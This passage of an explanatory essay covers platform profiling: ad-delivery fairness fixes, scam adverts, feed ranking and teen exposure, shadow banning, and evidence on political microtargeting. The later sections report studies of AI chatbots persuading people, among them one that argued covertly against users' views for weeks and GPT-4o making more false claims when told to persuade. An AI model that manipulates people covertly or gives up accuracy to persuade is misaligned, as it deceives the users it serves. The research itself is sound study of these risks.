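The invented auction shows two ways to even out an audience. Suppose the garden chair company is now bidding against a housing advert with the same numbers as the loan, and Omar's group sees the housing advert too often while Lena's sees it too rarely. The system could raise the bid for people like Lena from $20 to over $50, so that they see the advert too. Or it could cut the bid for people like Omar to below $10, so that neither group sees it. Both reduce the variance, but the second, known as levelling down, helps nobody.

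Imana and colleagues tested the remedy in 2025 and found that the system does what the settlement asked. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each with a budget of $20, and one advert in each pair carried the housing label that switches the system on. The adverts were for things like hair products, golf and insurance, because Meta requires the label on real housing adverts, which would have left no unlabelled versions for comparison. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of those tests. Gender variance was mostly low even without the system.

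Adverts run with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a given number of people cost advertisers 12% more. In four of six tests, both groups saw the hair advert less, which is levelling down in practice.

Meta's voluntary extension of the correction to job and credit adverts looked weak. The audience for the hair advert was 60% to 65% Black without a label, 43% to 44% Black with the housing label, and 55% to 60% Black with a job or credit label. This test used only one advert, but it suggests that Meta corrects less where no court requires it.

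The settlement also counts views instead of people, so an advert that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times counts as perfectly balanced. It gives every advert equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta has done so, but the outside reviewer who checks compliance relies on figures that Meta supplies.

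A simpler fix in the same study, splitting the advertiser's budget into a separate campaign for each group, reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost less. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a version of this with a US state agency that was using Google search adverts to tell people about grants and advice for small businesses. Women own only 39% of American businesses, and the agency wanted to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, the adverts consistently went more to users whom Google had labelled male.

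Splitting the budget reduced the skew, but it raised another problem. Google cannot guess everyone's gender, and it lets advertisers target its "male" and "female" groups but not the "unknown" one. People who leave few traces online are more likely to be poor, so an agency that targeted only the labelled groups could miss some of those who most need public help. Corpus and Koenecke therefore kept the unknown users in their design. Their design cost less than targeting by gender throughout and was less skewed than ignoring gender. But someone has to notice the skew and pay to correct it, and the women who missed the original adverts had no way to know the adverts existed.

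### Scam adverts

Scammers intend harm but may not know who will pay them, so the platform finds the victims. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites an article by the Bloomberg reporter Zeke Faux. Scammers told him in 2018 that they once had to guess which fake celebrity endorsement would work on whom, but that Facebook now did this for them. It recorded who clicked and who bought the advertised pills, then found others who were likely to buy.

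In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. The full Reuters report is on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

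Meta's staff also wrote in the documents that people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match adverts to their interests. Reuters gives no figure for how many more, and no outsider has published a test. In the auction, a click raises the predicted chance that the person will respond to similar adverts, which raises the value of those adverts the next time a space opens. Someone who clicked only to check whether an offer was genuine looks much the same to the system as a keen customer. Users could hardly foresee that a click would have this effect.

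Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, according to the documents. If those estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% are frauds, and Meta bans none of the ten. Instead, it charges likely scammers more to win auctions, which it calls "penalty bids". How it calculates the penalty is not public. Suppose that a scam advert is worth $0.30 for Omar and $0.12 for Lena, that the chairs are still worth $0.10, and that the penalty halves the value of the scam. For Lena, the scam falls to $0.06, below the chairs, so she stops seeing it. For Omar, it falls to $0.15, so he still sees it. A penalty like this would reduce the number of scam adverts but give the least protection to the people who are most likely to fall for them.

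Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate adverts, and said the true figure was lower, but declined to supply it. He said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed over 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Tests of the penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

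Part of this is consistent with the documents, which also record plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025. But they describe a limit on the team that vetted advertisers, which could cost the company no more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of 2025. Stone said that this was not a hard limit. In a second report, on adverts from China, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a dedicated team had cut banned content's share of Chinese revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said had always been temporary, and the share was back to about 16% by mid-2025. Either way, the amount of fraud depended heavily on how hard Meta tried to stop it, so it is difficult to blame only the swindlers.

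Some people see far more problematic adverts than others. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) recorded the adverts that 132 Americans saw on Facebook on their computers for three months each, and classified over 32,000 of them. For the typical participant, about 10% were deceptive, clickbait, banned by Facebook's own rules or on sensitive subjects such as gambling. Some participants saw more than three times that share. Older participants saw more deceptive adverts and more clickbait, and Black participants saw more clickbait. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic adverts, and the differences between groups persisted among adverts open to every American adult, so Facebook's delivery system must have caused part of the skew. Advertisers also contributed by targeting sensitive adverts more narrowly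 than ordinary ones. The panel was small, and the study did not measure whether the adverts harmed participants.

Governments have started to act on scam adverts. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company had profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On December 3, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its yearly revenue (ABC News, 2026, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). The Commission found millions of deceptive adverts with billions of views in the EU. Its complaints concern how Meta assesses the risk, detects fake accounts and handles reports, not personalisation as such. Meta rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million adverts in the past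 year.

### Do relevant adverts benefit people?

Platforms defend how they deliver adverts by saying that everyone gains when people see adverts that interest them, and much of the time this is probably right. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the country music list went to an audience that was 80% white and the hip-hop list to one that was 13% white. The researchers accept that the platform may have been matching adverts to people's interests as intended, and few people would call the result a harm. Most adverts in the 2023 panel were not problematic either.

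Small advertisers probably gain as well, since a business that cannot afford to reach everybody needs the platform to find likely customers. When Meta's remedy overrode some of the platform's choices about who saw an advert, reaching people cost 12% more on budgets of $20. This is a rough guide to what a small business would lose, though some of the extra cost came from Meta's design, since the split-budget method was cheaper. Corpus and Koenecke add that where groups respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery makes advertising less efficient even if the predictions are perfect.

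The defence is weaker when responding to an advert is a poor sign that the person will benefit. Someone who clicks on an advert for garden chairs probably wants chairs. But someone likely to respond to an advert for a fake investment scheme is a likely victim, so better predictions increase the harm. The state agency's adverts were a different exception, because the agency wanted to reach both women and men, not just the people most likely to click.

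Loan adverts are harder to judge. Men in the 2023 panel saw more financial adverts than women did, but the researchers note that this category includes both exploitative and useful products. Nobody can tell from the platform's records of clicks and applications whether Omar gained from his advert, because they don't include how he would have fared without it.

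## What does a personalised feed do to the people it profiles?

Nobody bids to place ordinary posts in a feed, so their position depends mainly on how the platform expects a user to react. Platforms also remove some posts and show others to fewer people. Profiling can therefore affect someone both as a reader and as an author.

### How a feed ranks posts

For each post that might appear, the recommender system estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

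score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A ranking system can score a post by adding up the probabilities that the user will react to it in various ways, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much that kind of reaction counts. The probabilities depend on the user's profile, and the platform's staff choose the weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes this sum as the typical core of a ranking system, to which the full version often adds hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

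Suppose a platform weights a like at 1 and a comment at 15, and has two posts it could show Marta. Post A is a friend's photograph of a lake, and post B is a stranger's complaint that hikers ruin the countryside.

| | Chance that Marta likes it | Chance that she comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 5% | 3% | 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 15 = 0.50 |

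Marta is half as likely to like post B, but it scores twice as high because she is three times as likely to argue with it in the comments. Post B ranks higher whenever a comment is worth more than 2.5 likes.

Facebook once valued comments even more highly. A leaked internal note from 2018 listed 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a "significant" comment, according to a CNN Business report on KEYT's website. With those weights, post A would score 0.40 and post B 0.95. But Facebook could also multiply the points by 0.3 when the people involved were strangers. That would cut post B to 0.285 and put post A first again, and Marta would not know these numbers.

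In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, presented the new ranking as a way to give people more chances to interact with those they care about. The ranking also favoured posts that drew angry emojis. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook's own research found posts with many of these emojis were more likely to contain misinformation and poor-quality news. The company eventually cut the emoji's weight in the ranking to zero.

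X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to it, counts about sixty predicted reactions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply has ten times that, and a report to the moderators has −234. The weights multiply each viewer's predicted chance of reacting, not the number of people who have already reacted, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Rare reactions also need large weights to make any difference to the score. The weights keep changing, so even a user who studied the formula would soon be out of date. The penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 in December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

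### The feedback loop

If Marta argues under the complaint about hikers, the system records a comment and raises its estimate of how likely she is to comment on similar posts. Those posts score higher the next day, which gives her more chances to argue. Posts she never saw produce no data, so the system cannot learn whether she would have preferred them. X's code partly addresses this by sometimes lifting a little-seen post from a small account to about fifteenth place in the feed.

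A personalised feed can amplify small differences between people. Suppose two girls, Nadia and Ruth, each have a feed in which 5% of the posts are about dieting. Nadia reacts to diet posts 1.5 times as often as to other posts, while Ruth reacts to both equally often. If the system multiplies the ratio of diet posts to other posts in Nadia's feed by 1.5 after each round, diet posts make up 29% of her feed after five rounds and 75% after ten. Ruth's share stays at 5%. A real feed would probably not go that far, because real systems limit this kind of growth. X's code, for example, lowers the score of each further post by the same author and favours variety.

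The best recent evidence of such a loop comes from X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what people say they value with what the platform shows them. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded two of their feeds, one showing accounts they followed and one that X selected, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The users also completed a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism.

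Posts from the accounts that people followed reflected their values, but the posts that X's ranking was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. This is partly because people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers think the system gives them disproportionate weight. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the senior author, Michael Bernstein, said that platforms misread every kind of reaction as a wish for more of the same.

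The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supplied some of the missing evidence. He wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said X had since cut ragebait to about a tenth by favouring replies to friends' posts. X's published code appears to include this change, with a reply weight of 20 instead of 5 for posts by people who follow each other. The 2024 figures may therefore overstate the problem on X today.

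A person can also reinforce the feedback loop without reacting to a post. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted with approval that the code did not appear to predict whether users would pause on a post, since ranking by pauses would promote things people can't help staring at. X's code now includes a small weight for predicted viewing time, so that 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. Someone who keeps looking at a picture because it upsets them adds to its score.

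### What vulnerable teenagers see

Meta has studied whether Instagram shows different posts to teenagers who feel bad about their bodies. Reuters reported on the internal study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle republished the story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the posts those teenagers saw over three months.

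For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. This category covered posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, contained judgements about body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Posts about risky behaviour, cruelty, suffering and mature themes made up 27% of the 223's feeds, compared with 13.6% for the others.

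Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. The feedback loop suggests that both could be true, since a girl who looks longer at such pictures because she is unhappy may be shown more of them, without anyone deciding to target unhappy girls. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought its methods were robust and that it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content. The figures show a gap in exposure but do not measure how much harm resulted.

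The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that might be unsuitable for teenagers. The tools looked for violations of Instagram's rules, and most of these posts didn't violate them. Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the research showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram since July 2025.

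Meta objected more strongly to how people read its earlier research on teenagers, which leaked in 2021. In a note it added to the slides, the company said that the results rested on participants' own perceptions and that the method could not support causal claims about Instagram and mental health. This is a fair criticism of surveys, but the later study answers part of it because the researchers looked at what the teenagers had actually seen.

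Outsiders cannot easily sample real teenagers' feeds, so they set up test accounts. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, a campaign group and five members of a youth coalition tested five new Instagram accounts with the default teen protections on. Over two weeks in 2025, Instagram recommended sexual content to all five and body-image or disordered-eating content to four. Another report, described in Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, found that Instagram recommended sexual, violent and self-harm content to accounts set up for fictional teenagers.

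These tests show that the protections can fail, but five accounts are far too few to estimate how often a real teenager sees such posts. Both tests measured what Instagram recommended and could not measure the effects of long exposure.

### What the courts have found

Courts have gone further than the researchers and assigned responsibility for harm. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook and for exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The companies failed to overturn the $6 million award (Law360,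 *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, July 2026).

A judge in the New Mexico case made a broader finding in August. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he found Meta had helped to fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay for treatment and prevention. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), he found that the platforms were a "significant contributing factor". He did not order Meta to change its algorithms, because he thought this could conflict with constitutional speech protections and Section 230, the law that largely shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Meta said it would appeal.

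The largest case ended in a settlement, without a finding. More than two dozen states told a federal jury in California that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported on August 26 that 47 states were involved, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counted 29 in the deal that the judge approved. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because even an unlikely loss would be ruinously expensive.

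A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than scientists usually apply to cause and effect. The verdicts also concern entire products. Endless scrolling, notifications and messages from strangers can harm a child even on a platform that builds no profile, so a finding against Instagram does not establish how much of the harm came from personalised ranking. The Los Angeles verdict found the platforms liable to one woman and does not show how many other users they harmed.

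### Hidden posts and mistaken removals

Filtering can also harm people who write posts. If a platform deletes a post, its author can see that it is gone. If the platform demotes the post instead, which users call shadow banning, it stays up but fewer people see it. The author notices only that few people responded, which also happens to posts that nobody finds interesting.

*Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023), a briefing for European regulators, describes internal TikTok documents that two news sites obtained. TikTok instructed moderators to mark disabled people's videos as visible only in the country of upload. It also put overweight and LGBT users on a list of people at risk of bullying and capped the reach of their videos regardless of content. TikTok profiled these users to protect them, but the restrictions reduced their audience. Szymielewicz and Głowacka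 say that users have no effective way to contest a platform's suppression of their posts.

X applies stricter rules when it recommends a post to strangers, and 26 of its checks don't apply if the viewer follows the author. Its spam filters for recommended posts are also set to catch as much spam as possible, which produces more false positives. An author who asks followers whether they can see a post may therefore hear that everything is fine, even though the post never reaches anyone else. This harms a new writer with thirty followers far more than a celebrity.

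Reading the code doesn't always show what a platform is doing. Mick found that X automatically labels posts that seem to push people to reply and that, by X's own description, a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. But the public code is missing one switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. Users mostly have to guess. In *Who is the algorithm?*, which includes a study of shadow banning based on online forums, Savolainen (2023) argues that users help to shape these systems but have little control over how their behaviour becomes data.

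Filters that remove posts face the same trade-off between misses and false positives as models that guess people's traits. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts promote eating disorders. A loose filter might catch 900 of them but also remove 3% of the other posts, which is 2,970 innocent posts. A strict filter that removes only 0.1% of the innocent posts would take down 99 of them, but might catch just 400 of the harmful ones. The strict filter is better for the authors of innocent posts, but it would leave up 600 harmful posts that vulnerable readers could see, compared with 100 under the loose filter.

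People whose harmless posts are wrongly removed are often discussing the problem the filter targets. In the case Meta calls the *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle*, the company at first took down a post by someone who described having had an eating disorder, hoped to raise awareness and thanked people for their support. It also removed a picture from a mental health professional's advice on how to talk about thin people's weight. Such posts use much the same words as the harmful ones, so a filter is more likely to confuse the two.

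Szymielewicz and Głowacka say that platforms usually prefer strict hate speech filters, which remove only clear cases, and they attribute this to the commercial value of provocative posts. A more respectable reason is to avoid silencing people by mistake. Either way, the posts that the filter misses harm the targets of abuse.

### The platforms' defence

Platforms argue that personalised feeds give people what they want, and users' behaviour partly supports this. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds closer to chronological order. Over the next three months, these users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. People evidently find ranked feeds more absorbing. Many also discover ideas, jokes and hobbies in them that they would never have searched for.

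Neither time spent nor Meta's count of extra views shows whether people are glad of what they see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter by comparing its ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people reranked their feeds by values they had chosen, and the new order was uncorrelated with the usual one. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished the news that draws more engagement from the news an ideal feed would put first.

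People's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. Most people would rather claim to enjoy serious journalism than gossip, and Epstein warns that feeds ranked by stated values could trap people among others who share those values. Better controls might help, since X gives a large negative weight to the prediction that a user will mark a post "not interested". But Szymielewicz and Głowacka cite research by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that found YouTube's buttons for rejecting videos did not effectively stop unwanted recommendations.

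Defenders of the platforms also say that social media has only a small effect on the average user's wellbeing. This may well be true, but a small average can hide a large effect on a few people:

average effect = share harmed × effect on them + share not harmed × effect on them

Suppose a personalised feed raises the wellbeing of 950 out of 1,000 users by half a point, on a scale from 0 to 100, and lowers that of the other 50 by 12 points. The average effect is a loss of 0.125 points (0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 12), which most people would call negligible.

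An experiment that recruited from all users would need to be very large to detect the harm. If wellbeing differs between people by about 20 points (one standard deviation), researchers would need roughly 400,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the average loss. If they could recruit only people like the 50, they would need about 44 in each group. A small average loss could come from a minority like this or from an equally small effect on everyone.

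Meta's study of 1,149 teenagers shows how an average can hide a minority. The average share of eating-disorder-adjacent posts in their feeds works out to about 4.7%, less than half the share that the 223 most troubled teenagers saw. Meta could separate this group because it had both the teenagers' survey answers and their feeds, which outside researchers rarely get together.

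## Can profiling be used to manipulate voters?

Some elections are decided by a few thousand votes, so influencing a small minority of users can change the result for everyone. People have argued since 2018 about whether profiles can shift that many votes. The argument usually starts with Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that gained access to Facebook users' information through their friends.

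### What Cambridge Analytica did

In June 2014 SCL, the British group that included Cambridge Analytica, signed a contract with the company of Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose Facebook app paid people a small fee to take a personality quiz. Facebook had just stopped new apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it let existing apps keep doing so for a while. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, this made Kogan's older app very attractive to Cambridge Analytica. At first, almost half of the people who took the quiz refused to share their Facebook profiles. The app then gave them an assurance that the FTC called deceptive.

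In its complaint, the FTC (2019) counted 250,000 to 270,000 people who used the app and 50 to 65 million of their friends. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, puts the number of users at about 300,000 worldwide, roughly one for every 290 people whose data the app may have collected. The friends' only protection was a privacy setting that stopped other people's apps from reading their data.

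Kogan used the quiz answers and likes to model personality, then scored the quiz-takers' friends, who had never taken the quiz. SCL matched the results by name, date of birth and location to a database it had built from voter records and purchased consumer data. This produced scores for about 30 million American voters, covering how often they voted, which party they probably favoured and their personalities.

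*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) recounts how Alexander Nix, who ran the firm, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. SCL's marketing claimed over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO searched 700 terabytes of seized and donated material and concluded that this was probably an exaggeration. It found that the firm relied mostly on free, widely used software, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and that some of its staff doubted them.

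The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 US presidential election, but it could not trace specific data to a specific part of a campaign. It found no role for Cambridge Analytica in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries and a limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. The data Kogan passed on could not have helped there because it concerned American voters. Without a record of which profiles shaped which adverts, nobody can compare the people the firm targeted with similar people it left alone, so the effect on votes is unknown.

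### Is a tailored message more persuasive?

In his pitch, Nix claimed that profiles let a campaign tailor its messages, that tailored messages persuade better than one good message for everybody, and that this advantage changes elections. Researchers have confirmed that tailoring is possible, and it has become very cheap. Simchon and colleagues asked two language models to rewrite political adverts for people who are open to new experiences and for people who prefer the familiar. On the researchers' measure of openness, GPT-3's two versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, while the newer ChatGPT's differed by 0.51.

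The evidence is mixed on whether tailored adverts persuade better. MIT News' *Study* describes the best early test, by Tappin and colleagues in 2023. The researchers showed over 23,000 people one of many video adverts, either for an American immigration bill or for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They used the reactions to train a model to predict which advert would work best on whom. Then they showed over 5,000 new people the best advert overall, a random one, or one the model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics.

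Choosing adverts by a single characteristic of the voter, such as party, made them up to 70% more effective than the best general advert. At that rate, if the general advert would have moved opinion by 2 points, the targeted one would have moved it by 3.4. Using more characteristics added nothing, which weakens the case for buying personality profiles, because a campaign can often get a voter's party from public records. The advantage also varied between the two issues and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

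Simchon and colleagues tested whether political adverts are more persuasive when they match the reader's personality. They asked British volunteers to rate the persuasiveness of ten real political adverts from Facebook on a scale from 1 to 5, and measured the volunteers' openness. In both studies, with 440 and 804 people, volunteers rated an advert as slightly more persuasive when its openness score was close to their own. The effect was less than half as large for adverts rewritten by ChatGPT, and not statistically significant for those rewritten by GPT-3.

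In a simulation based on these results, perfect matching led another 2,490 people in every 100,000 to rate an advert's persuasiveness at or above the middle of the scale. Simchon and colleagues describe these people as persuaded and point out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But people can find an advert persuasive without changing their minds, let alone their votes. Such ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in people's attitudes or intentions, based on the correlation of 0.41 that Simchon and colleagues cite.

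In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write each reader a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. Some messages used up to nine true details about the reader, some used false details, and some used none.

| Message | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Tailored to true facts about the reader | 4.83 points |
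| Tailored to false facts | 3.12 points |
| One general message for everybody | 6.20 points |

The gap between the tailored and the general message could be due to chance, but the general message did significantly better than the one built on false facts. A campaign that relies on a bad profile may therefore do worse than one with no profile. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found, in experiments on two issues, that customised messages were no better than a generic one, although all but one kind of AI message shifted attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 points.

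### Chatbots that know whom they are arguing with

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up 600 ten-minute debates in which 900 participants faced either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

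When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. The widely quoted figure that the AI won 64% of the time comes from this result (1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 0.64) and leaves out debates in which the two were equally persuasive. Human opponents who received the same facts were no more persuasive than those who did not.

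Personalisation seemed to explain the AI's advantage, because GPT-4 without the facts was not significantly better than a person, and the original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with them. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the second claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to more than a doubling.

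A much larger study provides strong evidence that personalisation adds little to the persuasiveness of chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Some versions of personalisation used nine facts about the person, as well as their opinion and their reasons for it. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, compared with an average effect of about 9.4 points for a conversation. An experiment the size of Salvi and colleagues' could not reliably detect a gain this small.

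Telling the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence added more than five times as much, 2.29 points over a plain instruction to persuade. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot with every persuasive advantage would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points while getting about 30% of its claims wrong. The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion.

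### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the tailored message looks better than one aimed at the wrong kind of person but worse than a good general message. Simchon and colleagues compared close matches with poor ones, which is an easier test. Tailoring helps a campaign only if it beats a good general message, and campaigns are well placed to find one. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 adverts that 51 American campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people, in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*.

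The method of tailoring also matters. Tappin and colleagues' model learned from how thousands of people had reacted to each advert, while GPT-4 had no such data for predicting what would appeal to, say, a religious woman of 50. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its predictions may have been wrong or based on stereotypes. They also consider whether the best arguments on these issues appeal to most people. In contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz and others, reports that ChatGPT's messages matched to psychological traits did influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Together, the studies suggest that tailoring sometimes helps a little, mostly when it uses one or two obvious characteristics.

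### From opinions to votes

If a campaign's adverts reach 200,000 voters and raise its support among them by half a percentage point, it gains 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 votes. Its lead grows by 1,000 if those people would otherwise have stayed at home, and by 2,000 if they would have voted for its only rival. Neither gain would change the result of a race decided by 30,000 votes, but either would be enough to decide one with a margin of 800. Close races do occur, as in 2016, when Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.27% of the vote.

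If tailoring makes an advert 70% more effective, the profile added about 410 of the 1,000 votes, and the best general advert would have won the other 590 or so. A rival who targets voters equally well could cancel out some or all of that gain.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment in which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used a purpose-built chatbot in ordinary life. After four weeks, some participants had a version that spent the next eight weeks arguing against their own view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. It used a very small profile, only the participant's existing opinion on that issue.

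The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted attitudes in a different group by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden version gained 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open one gained 21. Four in ten participants in the hidden group never saw the argument because their conversations rarely led to it. Those whose conversations offered more openings saw it more often but were no more persuaded.

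Hidden persuasion also led participants to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which pay people to sit through an argument, probably overstate the danger to elections. They deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, so a company willing to risk more could perhaps achieve more. If the 1-point gain is real, it would mean 2,000 votes in the invented campaign.

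Advertisers can reach voters who haven't raised the subject of politics, and may find it easier to discourage them from voting than to change whom they support. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for alarm. In the six weeks before the 2016 election, about 13,500 Americans ran an app that recorded the adverts they saw. The researchers identified 59,771 Facebook adverts that told people to boycott the election, misled them about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate the viewer was likely to support. One told Black Americans not to vote. A Russian operation had bought it and targeted users interested in topics such as Martin Luther King.

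The researchers then matched participants to official records of who had voted. Turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen such adverts and 67.8% among comparable people who had not, a gap of 1.86 points. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of closely contested states saw a disproportionate share of these adverts. The estimated gap among them was about 17 points, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

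Kim and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see the adverts. They argue that exposure is free of self-selection because users don't choose their adverts, but the platform may well show a "don't bother voting" advert to people who already seem disengaged. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, including whether people had voted before, and found no sign that the groups' turnout already differed in 2012. Still, the turnout gap linked to the adverts was not significant when they compared the exposed group with people who had seen only other political adverts, and it disappeared when they compared it with people who had seen no political adverts.

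The estimate of 4.7 million lost votes nationally applies the 1.86 points to about 250 million people, roughly the entire voting-age population, so it would hold only if everyone had seen these adverts. The results make some effect on turnout plausible, particularly among the groups that advertisers targeted, but they don't show that the adverts changed who won.

### Feeds and political attitudes

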